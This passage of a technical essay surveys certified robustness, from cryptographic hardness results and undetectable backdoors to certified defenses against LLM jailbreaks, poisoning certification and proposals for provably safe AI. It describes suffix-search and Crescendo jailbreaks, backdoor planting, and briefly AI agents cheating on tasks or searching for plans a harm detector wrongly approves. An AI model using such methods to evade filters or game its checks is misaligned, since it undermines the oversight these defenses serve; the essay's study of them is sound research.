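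Cryptographers can also turn a moderate failure rate into a negligible one. If no efficient algorithm solves a type of puzzle more than half the time, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of solving every puzzle in a long list of independent ones. Garg and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. Repetition does not help a classifier in the same way, because a picture with an adversarial example inside the radius still has one when the network classifies it again.

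### The missing security parameter

Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's search with almost no extra burden on the user, but no known setting in a certified defense doubles the certified radius as easily.

Randomized smoothing has two obvious candidates for a security parameter: the noise level σ and the number of votes. Increasing either can raise the certified radius, but more noise also lowers accuracy. At a fixed σ, raising the largest radius that the votes can certify from 5σ to 6σ takes about 290 times as many votes. The work grows roughly exponentially with the square of the radius, and the defender has to do it, not the attacker.

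Larger networks improve certified robustness only slightly. Doubling the size of LipNeXt's ImageNet network reduced the share of images without a correct, certified answer at radius 1 by 1.3 percentage points, whereas adding one bit to a cryptographic key halves an attacker's chance of guessing it.

Smoothing has one setting, the confidence level, that behaves like a security parameter, because a much smaller chance of a false certificate requires only moderately more votes. But higher confidence does not enlarge the certified radius.

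An unlimited radius would be an unreasonable goal, because a large enough ball around any picture contains pictures of other things. A fairer equivalent of key length would be a parameter that reduces the uncertified share of pictures toward zero at a fixed radius. This seems possible on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found that the closest training pictures with different labels were about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A perfect classifier could therefore tolerate changes of just over 0.1, but the best certified accuracy is about 40% at a radius less than a third of that size.

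### Do ciphers have it easier because people design them?

The designer of a cipher chooses every operation in it, but the designer of an image classifier has to accept photographs as they are. Error-correcting codes show how control over the input can provide robustness. Suppose a sender has to convey one of two labels and can choose the input. If the sender repeats the label bit 101 times, a majority vote recovers the label even after an attacker changes any 50 bits. With 1,001 copies, it tolerates 500 changes. The input length therefore acts as a security parameter for robustness, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

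More efficient codes can protect an entire message. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) uses them to design classification tasks on m bits that an efficient classifier can solve even after any m/8 bits are changed, or 384 bits of a 3,072-bit input. Photographs also contain some redundancy, but it wasn't designed to protect the label. Redundancy also explains why smoothing's radius grows sevenfold when someone enlarges a small picture seven times in each direction, but not when a camera takes a more detailed one.

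The freedom to design explains part of the difference, but secrecy matters as well. The number of changes a repetition code tolerates grows in proportion to its length, whereas the attacker's work against a good cipher grows exponentially with the length of the key. The gap between the user's work and the attacker's exists because the user knows the key and the attacker has to search for it. In the white-box threat model, a classifier has no secret, so it can't create a gap this way.

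Even when a classifier must fit data, robustness does not always reduce accuracy, at least in theory. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies data from a Gaussian distribution and considers all classifiers for which the probability that an input lies within distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr, for every r. Its algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest error among these robust classifiers, while the probability that an input lies within a chosen distance r of its boundary stays below a constant times Kr.

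The result does not provide a security parameter, though, because the share of vulnerable inputs may still grow in proportion to r. The algorithm is also far too slow for images. Its running time is roughly d^(K²/ε²) when Kr is no larger than about ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 coordinates, that is about 10³⁴⁹ steps with K = 1 and ε = 10%. Lange and colleagues write that robustness for large modern systems "remains far from reach".

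### Tasks where robust learning is intractable

Cryptographers have begun to apply their methods to these problems. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course taught by Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, covers robustness, backdoors and ways to certify worst-case correctness. But when researchers first connected computational hardness with adversarial examples, the hardness hindered the defender.

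*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every classifier known at the time was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper gives evidence that a shortage of data is not the reason. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a learner with unlimited time can find one using a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of N.

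Their main theorem concerns computation. For any small radius ε and any large radius M, there is a classification task with d-dimensional inputs such that:

- an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate classifier
- a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to determine a classifier that is robust to ℓ2 changes of size M
- no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a classifier that is robust even to changes of size ε

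A statistical-query algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Most of the common learning methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

The task is artificial in two ways. Its inputs look like Gaussian noise except along a few hidden directions, where the two classes are well separated but have nearly the same averages, variances and higher moments as the noise, so queries about averages reveal almost nothing. An extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but an attacker can erase it with a small change. The theorem does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest neighbour, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too.

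A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. The classifier has to distinguish random bits from the output of a generator based on the product of two large primes. This is easy for anyone who knows the primes and, under the assumption, infeasible for anyone else. An extra coordinate again reveals the label. The paper presents the robust classifier as efficient and able to tolerate changes comparable in size to the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the efficient version tolerates only a small, fixed number of changed bits, because it has to try every combination of changes. With 1,000 bits and five changes, there are about 8 trillion combinations.

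Degwekar and colleagues fixed this with error-correcting codes. Their theorem assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, there are tasks on m-bit inputs for which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn and an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to m/8 of the bits exists. But no efficient algorithm can learn a classifier for these tasks that does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

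Each input starts with its label. The rest is an error-correcting encoding of a random string z and one more bit, which is F(z) for one class and the opposite for the other. F is a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key. A classifier that contains the key can correct the attacker's changes, recompute F(z) and recover the label. A learner without the key can use only the first bit, which the attacker always sets to 0.

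They also constructed tasks that have a robust classifier but no efficient one. Another of their tasks, which they consider more natural, involves noisy codewords and has an efficient classifier that tolerates a number of changes proportional to √m.

None of these tasks resembles image classification, and Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse that makes this difference matter. If an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist. They can be built from the attacked inputs, because the two classes are statistically very different yet no efficient learner can tell them apart. The three researchers would be very surprised if photographs turned out to be a source of cryptography, so they optimistically suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is a fast way to learn one that nobody has found yet.

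They acknowledge a gap in this argument. Their converse applies only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, and learning robust image classifiers could be hard in a weaker sense. Photographs have a counterpart to the label bit in the fragile features that Tsipras and colleagues described, but no obvious counterpart to the secret key. The theorems therefore show that computation can be the obstacle, but give little reason to think it is the obstacle for photographs.

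### Robustness against efficient attackers only

Garg and colleagues used computational hardness to help the defender. They start with any classifier for any task and attach to every input x a digital signature of x and the public key for checking it. The new classifier reports tampering if the signature is invalid and otherwise applies the original classifier to x.

An attacker who alters x must forge a signature for the altered version. Substituting a public key whose private key the attacker knows would take more changes than the rules allow, because an error-correcting code protects the public key. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying every possibility, and because signatures are short, the total change stays small.

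Suppose the original classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, and small changes can fool it on 95%. Garg and colleagues' theorem then implies that efficient attackers succeed on barely more than 5% of the signed inputs, because they can't find most of the adversarial examples in a reasonable time. Attackers with unlimited computing power still succeed on at least 95%.

The attacker can still easily make the classifier refuse to answer, because changing a single bit of x makes the signature invalid. The theorem counts this refusal as a success for the defender. Garg and colleagues therefore designed another task in which the classifier must always give a label. The label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't, and each input has many copies of its signature so that the attacker cannot destroy them all. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but attackers with unlimited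 computing power can turn every 0 into a 1, and so succeed half the time. This task is even further from a practical one, since the label only indicates whether the signature is valid.

They also proved that any such gap requires hardness. If unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones on data that one can sample efficiently, then one can generate logic formulas that almost certainly have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve more than a negligible fraction of the time. The formulas express the attacker's task of finding an input within the allowed distance that gets the wrong label.

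Garg and colleagues left open whether natural problems such as image classification allow this kind of protection. Their construction needs an honest party to sign each input before the attacker touches it. A camera could sign its pictures to protect the files from later changes, but it would also sign a picture of a stop sign that someone had covered with stickers.

A more recent result applies to every learnable classification task, including natural ones, and does not limit the attacker to a norm ball. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that at least one of two things is true if a computing budget slightly below √S is enough to learn the task. Either an attacker with a budget of about S can prepare a batch of inputs that fools every defender with a budget below √S, or a defender with a budget of about S can publish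 a model that withstands every attacker with a budget below √S. The inputs must look natural enough that the defender does not flag them at an unusual rate.

The gap between the defender's and the attacker's computation is only quadratic. Ignoring constants, a defender who performed 10²⁰ operations would be safe from attackers who perform fewer than 10¹⁰, and a modern graphics card performs that many in well under a second. The guarantee is also weak, because with one choice of constants the protected model may still answer a quarter of the attacker's questions wrongly. The theorem also leaves open which of the two cases applies to image classification.

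In generative tasks, a question can have many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed such tasks where a defender who does further computation after seeing the question can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model published in advance.

### Judging a model that someone else trained

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that cryptography can also help a dishonest trainer. Under standard assumptions, the trainer can deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained robust one, even though the trainer can easily find an adversarial example for every input. A buyer therefore cannot confirm by testing that the classifier is robust, and for some training methods even inspecting all the weights does not help.

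A certificate from a sound method still guarantees that no adversarial example lies within the radius, whoever trained the network and however well they hid a backdoor. If the backdoor creates an adversarial example within the radius, the method cannot certify the input. The theorem limits how often certification can succeed. An efficient verifier that certified honestly trained networks but failed on backdoored ones would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. For the kinds of network the theorem covers, any efficient and sound verifier must therefore also fail on honestly trained networks that are robust.

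A buyer can avoid this problem by changing the classifier instead of examining it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of the input removes adversarial examples up to a chosen size, even if the trainer was malicious. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can plant a backdoor triggered by a larger change, and increasing the noise to cover that change reduces accuracy.

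Lange and colleagues describe two later methods that also work on a finished classifier. The 2025 method removes backdoors without detecting them. It combines the network's outputs for several related inputs, and works when the uncorrupted classifier is, for example, linear or a low-degree polynomial. The 2026 method addresses adversarial robustness in general and makes no assumption about the data. Given a classifier claimed to have few inputs near its decision boundary, it either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one that does have few. The radius it guarantees is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For an ImageNet picture, this factor is about 388.

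## Certificates for language models

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Both consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. In one well-known family of attacks, a program searches for a string of about 20 tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when a user adds it to the end of a harmful request.

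A token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers replace the norm ball with a limit on how many tokens an attacker may add, delete or swap. Even a limit of one token can be too loose. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the example of changing one token to turn "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". No certificate should cover that edit, because the correct response changes too.

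A language model's output is also much larger than a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and many of them would be acceptable. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply, so every guarantee relies on a program or person to judge harm. As with spam images, an attacker who writes the whole prompt doesn't need to keep the changes small.

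### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoid several of these difficulties by certifying a filter instead of the language model. The filter reads a prompt and labels it harmful or not harmful, and the system refuses whatever the filter flags. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works with any such filter. If the attacker may append up to d tokens, it runs as follows:

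1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If an attacker adds 12 tokens to the end of a harmful request, erasing the last 12 tokens recovers the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the system refuses the attacked prompt, whatever the 12 tokens are. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter protect against all of them.

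For any harmful request P and any suffix α of at most d tokens, the theorem states that

probability of refusing P + α ≥ probability that the filter flags P.

Kumar and colleagues therefore needed no attacks to calculate their certified detection rate. They used the language model Llama 2 as the filter and ran it on 520 unmodified harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. It flagged 92% of them, so the procedure is certified to detect those same requests with any added suffix of up to 20 tokens. The proof extends the filter's measured accuracy from clean prompts to attacked ones, but it does not show that the filter is accurate. If the filter flags only half of some other kind of harmful request, the guarantee covers only that half.

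The certified detection rate means little without the share of safe prompts that pass, because a filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, 94% of safe prompts passed, but this figure was measured and has no proof. Each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.3% of texts, independently each time, 21 checks would reject about 6% of safe prompts. Some safe prompts also become harmful when their endings are erased, as "how to build a bomb shelter" does without its last word. The safe prompts in the experiment averaged only about 15 tokens, so the result may not hold for long documents.

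DistilBERT, a small classifier, did better after training on examples that included partly erased safe prompts. It flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, for a certified rate of 100%, and passed 98% of safe prompts. With 120 successes out of 120, the true rate on similar prompts is at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence.

The cost depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. If they can stand anywhere, the procedure has to try every possible set of up to d tokens. For a 50-token prompt with up to three erased, that is

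1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 checks.

The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 50 tokens, including the added ones.

| Position of the added tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 148 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20,876 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

At a thousand checks per second, the last entry would take about 3,600 years. Kumar and colleagues tested at most three scattered tokens, on 30 prompts. For suffixes, they also tried checking a random fifth of the versions, which still detected more than 90% of attacked prompts. This sampling method has no certificate, because the sample may leave out the original request.

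The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker changes even one word of the request, the original request is no longer among the erased versions. A long role-playing story around the request may also add more tokens than any practical d.

Erase-and-check refuses a prompt if the filter flags even one version of it. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions would be much weaker. An adversarial suffix of *a* tokens survives, at least in part, in *a* of the *d* + 1 versions, so the clean versions can form a majority only if *a* is at most *d*/2. They can drop the majority rule because they guard only against accepting harmful prompts, on the assumption that nobody wants a safe prompt refused. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is the user, but less so when the prompt includes a web page that someone else wrote.

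### Smoothing with random tokens

Chen and colleagues first measured how well existing defenses hold up against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. They improved an earlier suffix attack, mainly by ensuring that text was split into the same tokens during the search as in actual use. With 20 added tokens, the attack reduced robustness to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of four published defenses and three open models, and to 2% in the other. Defenses that randomly alter the prompt kept 62% to 88% robustness. The randomness disrupts the attacker's search even when a successful suffix exists, so Chen and colleagues did not take these figures as evidence of real robustness and looked for a proof instead.

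Certificates for language models adapt randomized smoothing, the method of voting over noisy copies, to text. One version blanks out each token with probability β. If an attacker has changed d tokens, a noisy copy of the attacked prompt is sure to match a copy of the original only when the noise blanks all d of them, which happens with probability βᵈ. In the worst case, the detector fails on all the remaining copies. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, only 1% of the copies are sure to match, so a majority vote cannot certify the result.

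Chen and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold until the detector rejects a prompt if more than about 0.0046% of its noisy copies look harmful. With four changed tokens, 0.1⁴ = 0.01% of copies are still protected, which is above the threshold, but with five, only 0.001% are. A detector this sensitive is usable only if it almost never flags a noisy copy of a harmless prompt, so they wrote its instructions to count unclear text as safe. They reported no false alarms on ordinary test requests, though this was measured rather than proved.

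With GPT-4o as the detector and noise that replaces tokens with random ones, the average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 changed tokens. No method could average more than about 2.12 there, because changing more words would make many of the requests harmless. The result is close to this limit for short requests, but the gap is larger for longer ones. Repeating each request five times raised the limit to 14.6 tokens, while the best certificate for Llama-3-8B averaged 6.84.

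For added suffixes, the average was 6.41 tokens, compared with the 20 that practical attacks use. The abstract attributes this result to GPT-4o, but it came from experiments with Llama-3-8B. The average is also inconsistent with the threshold of 0.046% that the appendix gives for β = 0.25, the value used in this experiment. At that threshold the formula allows at most five tokens, since 0.25⁶ is only 0.024%. The average fits the lower threshold of 0.0046%, which allows seven.

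Chen and colleagues' certificate for a detector guarantees only that slightly more than 0.0046% of the copies of an attacked prompt will look harmful, so a single run could miss the attack more than 99.99% of the time. They write that users need only a constant number of runs per prompt once developers have certified the detector, but using it as certified takes something like 100,000 runs per prompt, which they acknowledge restricts its practical use. The certificates do not cover tokens inserted into or deleted from the request, or long handwritten jailbreaks. The researchers also describe how to certify a language model's replies with a perfect judge, but they found no useful bound for that case.

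Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) certify a much larger radius in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method hides a random selection of the user's tokens from Llama-3-8B, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. With 70% of the tokens visible in each copy, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens under one attack.

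This radius does not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. The theorem requires the winning answer to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the condition derived in the proof is a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). No lead can exceed 1, so the correct condition can be met only if ρ is above ½. When 70% of tokens are visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. That token appears in 70% of the copies and, in the worst case, decides all of those votes, which are a majority. The method therefore cannot certify even one changed token at this setting.

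Even the incorrect formula would not give 14.6, because with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence it allows at most seven tokens. The remaining result is experimental and carries no guarantee. The defense reduced the success rate of a standard suffix attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses synonym replacement. For example, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a comment about an airline can change a model's judgment of whether the comment is positive. The method first has a language model keep only the most important words of a text. It then makes 1,000 copies with randomly chosen words replaced by synonyms, discards copies whose meaning has changed, and takes a majority vote among the answers to the rest. With GPT-3.5, the reported average radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for the topics of news articles and 1.16 for mathematical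 word problems. An earlier method that only masks words reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

These radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees, for three reasons:

- The proof assumes that if the random step replaces every word the attacker changed, the copies of the original and the attacked text are identical. But the method picks synonyms of the word it replaces, so an attacker who writes "polite" gets synonyms of "polite".
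- The formula contains a factor for how often the model changes its answer when the copies differ. Wang and colleagues approximate this factor by the vote share, under an independence assumption that they do not prove. A smaller factor gives a larger radius.
- The certificate applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text and may change which words the language model keeps.

The formal definition also covers replacing a word with any other word, not only with a synonym, so it includes changing a 7 to an 8 in a word problem, which usually changes the correct answer.

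### Conversations over several turns

An attacker who can't succeed with one prompt may succeed over several. In the Crescendo attack, the user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves toward the harmful one. Multiplying the guarantees for single turns gives a simple lower bound on the probability that the model stays safe throughout a conversation. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in each turn, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for ten turns with probability at least 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and for twenty with probability at least 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

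Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on this. They represent the state of a conversation as a point in space and group the points into clusters called modes. If a model is very safe within each mode and conversations rarely move between modes, the product falls more slowly. They also define safety persistence, which holds if, in every turn, there is a probability of at least β that the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. A model with this property stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ.

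They applied the method to six models, none newer than 2024. The table compares their bounds with the share of conversations that stayed safe when they ran a Crescendo-style attack.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Safe under attack, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Safe under attack, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
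| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

Even at face value, the best ten-turn figure guarantees only that about a third of conversations stay safe. The formal guarantee is also narrower than it appears in the table, because it covers only an attacker who edits up to five characters of a given message in each turn, whereas Crescendo writes entirely new messages. The measured results stayed above the bounds, but the theorem did not rule out worse ones. Liu and colleagues cite nearly perfect success for the original Crescendo attack in fewer than ten turns.

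The theorem's inputs are also estimated rather than proved. The theorem requires the lowest probability of staying safe across every state in a mode and every allowed message. Liu and colleagues estimate this from 100 samples per mode, but a finite sample of states cannot rule out another state with a lower probability. They also found the modes by clustering safe conversations, which may not include the states an attacker would reach.

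One of the paper's comparisons contradicts its own formula. The combined bound equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by a power of β, and β is at most 1, so the combined bound can never be larger. Yet for Llama-2-7B over five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for modes alone.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also tamper with a model's training data. Researchers can then measure the attack by the number of poisoned examples instead of edited tokens, and the proof holds whatever text those examples contain. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, build on an existing method for classifiers. They split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote on every token. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part, so k poisoned examples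 can change at most k votes. If the leading token is more than 2k votes ahead of the runner-up, k poisoned examples cannot change which token is chosen.

Requiring every token to stay the same is often too strict, because many different replies would be harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with 9 choosing "You", 7 choosing "To", and the other 4 each choosing a different word. An attacker can make "To" win with two poisoned examples, but needs six to make a harmful word with no votes win, because that word has to overtake both "You" and "To".

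For longer outputs, the models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the text before the next vote. The guarantee for the whole output is only as strong as the weakest guarantee for any of its tokens. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but it splits the votes among slightly different wordings, which weakens the guarantee.

The strongest result is for an assistant that must choose the right software tool for a task. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained a version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each. For the median test request, the certified radius was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. This is essentially the maximum for 500 voting models, and it requires almost all of them to agree.

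However, the assistant picked the right tool in only 67% of cases, up from 40% before fine-tuning. Like the certificates for images, this one can apply to a wrong choice. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3, although the models could run in parallel on more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but reduced the median radius to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

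Results were weaker for preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between two replies. With the training data split into 20 parts and OLMo-1B as the model, a plain vote certified the first token as stable for 95% of prompts against one poisoned example, but for only 46% against nine. The average length of the certified text fell from six tokens to half a token. The share of prompts whose first token was certified as valid fell from 100% to 55%.

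Ghitu and Wicker report that certifying many prompts together raises this last figure from 55% to 99%, because the attacker has to spread a fixed budget over all of them. That gain is doubtful, because a model trained on poisoned data can misbehave on every prompt at once, and the same idea improved the stability figure by less than one point. The theorem as printed also treats the share of prompts the attacker can corrupt as the share that remains safe.

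A separate experiment tested voting with 10% of the preference data poisoned, far more than the certificate covers. Voting still reduced the success rate of one attack on OLMo-1B from 49% to 6%. Neither the proof nor this experiment covers jailbreaks through the prompt. The certificates also assume that the attacker did not tamper with the pretraining data, because all the voting models start from the same pretrained model and would share any flaw in it.

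## What the record suggests about guarantees for aligned behavior

The certificates for language models cover a few changed tokens or a limited number of poisoned training examples. Anyone who hands real work to an AI system wants a much broader assurance, that it will do what its developers and users intend in whatever situation it meets. Researchers call such a system aligned. The history of certified robustness looks like bad news for proofs of alignment, and the argument runs as follows:

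1. Robustness to small changes is easy to specify. The label must stay the same for every input within a given distance.
2. Proving it is still costly after almost ten years of work. Even the largest LipNeXt network certifies fewer than half of ImageNet pictures, and only against changes too small to see.
3. Good behavior in general is much harder to specify than a constant label, and it has to hold for far more inputs and over long series of actions.
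4. Proofs of good behavior are therefore further off than proofs of robustness.

This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a deduction, and both step 2 and the move from step 3 to step 4 leave room for doubt.

### Testing the inference

Longer requirements can be easier to prove. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a specification thousands of lines long, and its developers proved that the code satisfies it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites seL4 as an example of what people can verify with enormous effort. The developers wrote the code with the proof in mind, whereas a neural network's weights are learned in training.

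Some facts about networks are trivial to prove, too. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat. If the last operation maps every number to the range from 0 to 1, the output lies in that range for all inputs, however large the network is.

Step 2 mixes two reasons for the shortage of certificates. A verifier may fail to certify an input because its bounds are loose or because the network has an adversarial example nearby. For De Palma's certified CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255, a perfect verifier would have raised certified accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the rest of the shortfall came from the networks. Similarly, if AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks, no method can prove that they never do, so developers have to stop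 the cheating first.

The inference also assumes that alignment needs a worst-case guarantee. In ordinary use, nobody is searching for the one input on which a system fails, and people trust accountants and pilots without a proof of their conduct. But worst cases matter once somebody looks for them, as users do when they try jailbreaks. An AI system that searches for the best way to reach a goal may also find cases that its instructions overlooked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this with Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it when a system optimizes for the measure.

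A failure that happens once in a million runs will happen about a thousand times in a billion. That rate would be excellent for errors in spreadsheet formulas but terrible for irreversible actions, which is where worst-case guarantees are most valuable. A rule against a specific irreversible action, such as making the DNA of a listed virus, is also far easier to specify than good behavior in general. The case for pessimism about guarantees is strongest where safety depends on a trained network's judgment over inputs that nobody can list.

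### The case for proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems that match or exceed human ability. Their main reason is that a proof is cheap to check, whoever wrote it. Even a system far more intelligent than any person cannot prove a false theorem, so people could demand a proof from an AI they don't trust and let a small, simple program check it. In their plan:

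1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI systems write ordinary code, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. Hardware refuses to run any code that lacks such a proof.

In one example of how mandatory safety proofs could prevent misuse, a terrorist group wants to use AI to design and spread a virus. The design software, computer chips, DNA synthesizer and drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could be stopped at any stage.

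Tegmark and Omohundro concede much of what the record of certified robustness shows. They expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Under their plan, neural networks would find the algorithms, and other tools would convert these into code that people can reason about. Nobody has done this for a whole modern language model. The plan requires translating a network instead of verifying it, and there is no comparable record for judging how hard that is.

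Dalrymple and sixteen coauthors propose a broader family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. The coauthors include Tegmark and Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Christian Szegedy, whose group was among the first to describe adversarial examples. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or computes an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

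Certificates for classifiers need no world model, because they concern only the network's output. Harm usually depends on what happens afterwards, and that has to come from the model. The model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

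(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only 37%. To guarantee 99%, ε would have to be about 0.001%.

Specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that captures everything people might want in every context). At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which trained neural networks interpret words such as "harm".

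That option makes adversarial examples possible again. A verifier could correctly prove that the harm detector will approve every plan the AI produces, even though some of those plans are harmful. An AI that searches for effective plans the detector will approve is then doing much the same thing as an attacker who searches for pictures a classifier gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification has to be very accurate to withstand this kind of search.

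### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of both papers objected in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and that engineers have never had a complete symbolic description of the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain program errors but did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

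Proving that a DNA synthesizer can never make anything harmful is harder still, because one would have to know what every possible sequence does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterial cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can take years to do its damage. Even with a perfect model of the body, a buyer would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits.

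The objection is weaker against more modest claims. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Proving this requires a list of sequences but no simulation of the body. Like a norm ball, though, the guarantee covers only what somebody could write down in advance, so it does not cover an attacker with a new pathogen.

Omohundro replies to critics that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety can be verified. Engineering fields already have formal models and design rules for this, and physicists have a well-tested theory of everything that happens at everyday energies. This is a good answer to the objection that complexity rules out verification in general, but it helps less with harm that occurs outside the designed system. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors against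 each other. Proving that its network messages will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a stranger's server requires a description of that server, which designing the program better does not provide.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's earlier suspicion that a proof of safety might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This is probably the least serious of the difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits.

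Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model, as the formula above does. Every safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Finally, an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so accurate models must be possible. It doesn't follow that people could read such a model or use it in a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest assuming that each person might take any action in a broad set, and proving safety for all of those actions. This is sound for the same reason that interval bounds are, and it has the same drawback. A set wide enough to include everything people might do also includes much that they never would,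 and the verifier may then be unable to prove anything.

### What cheap proofs change

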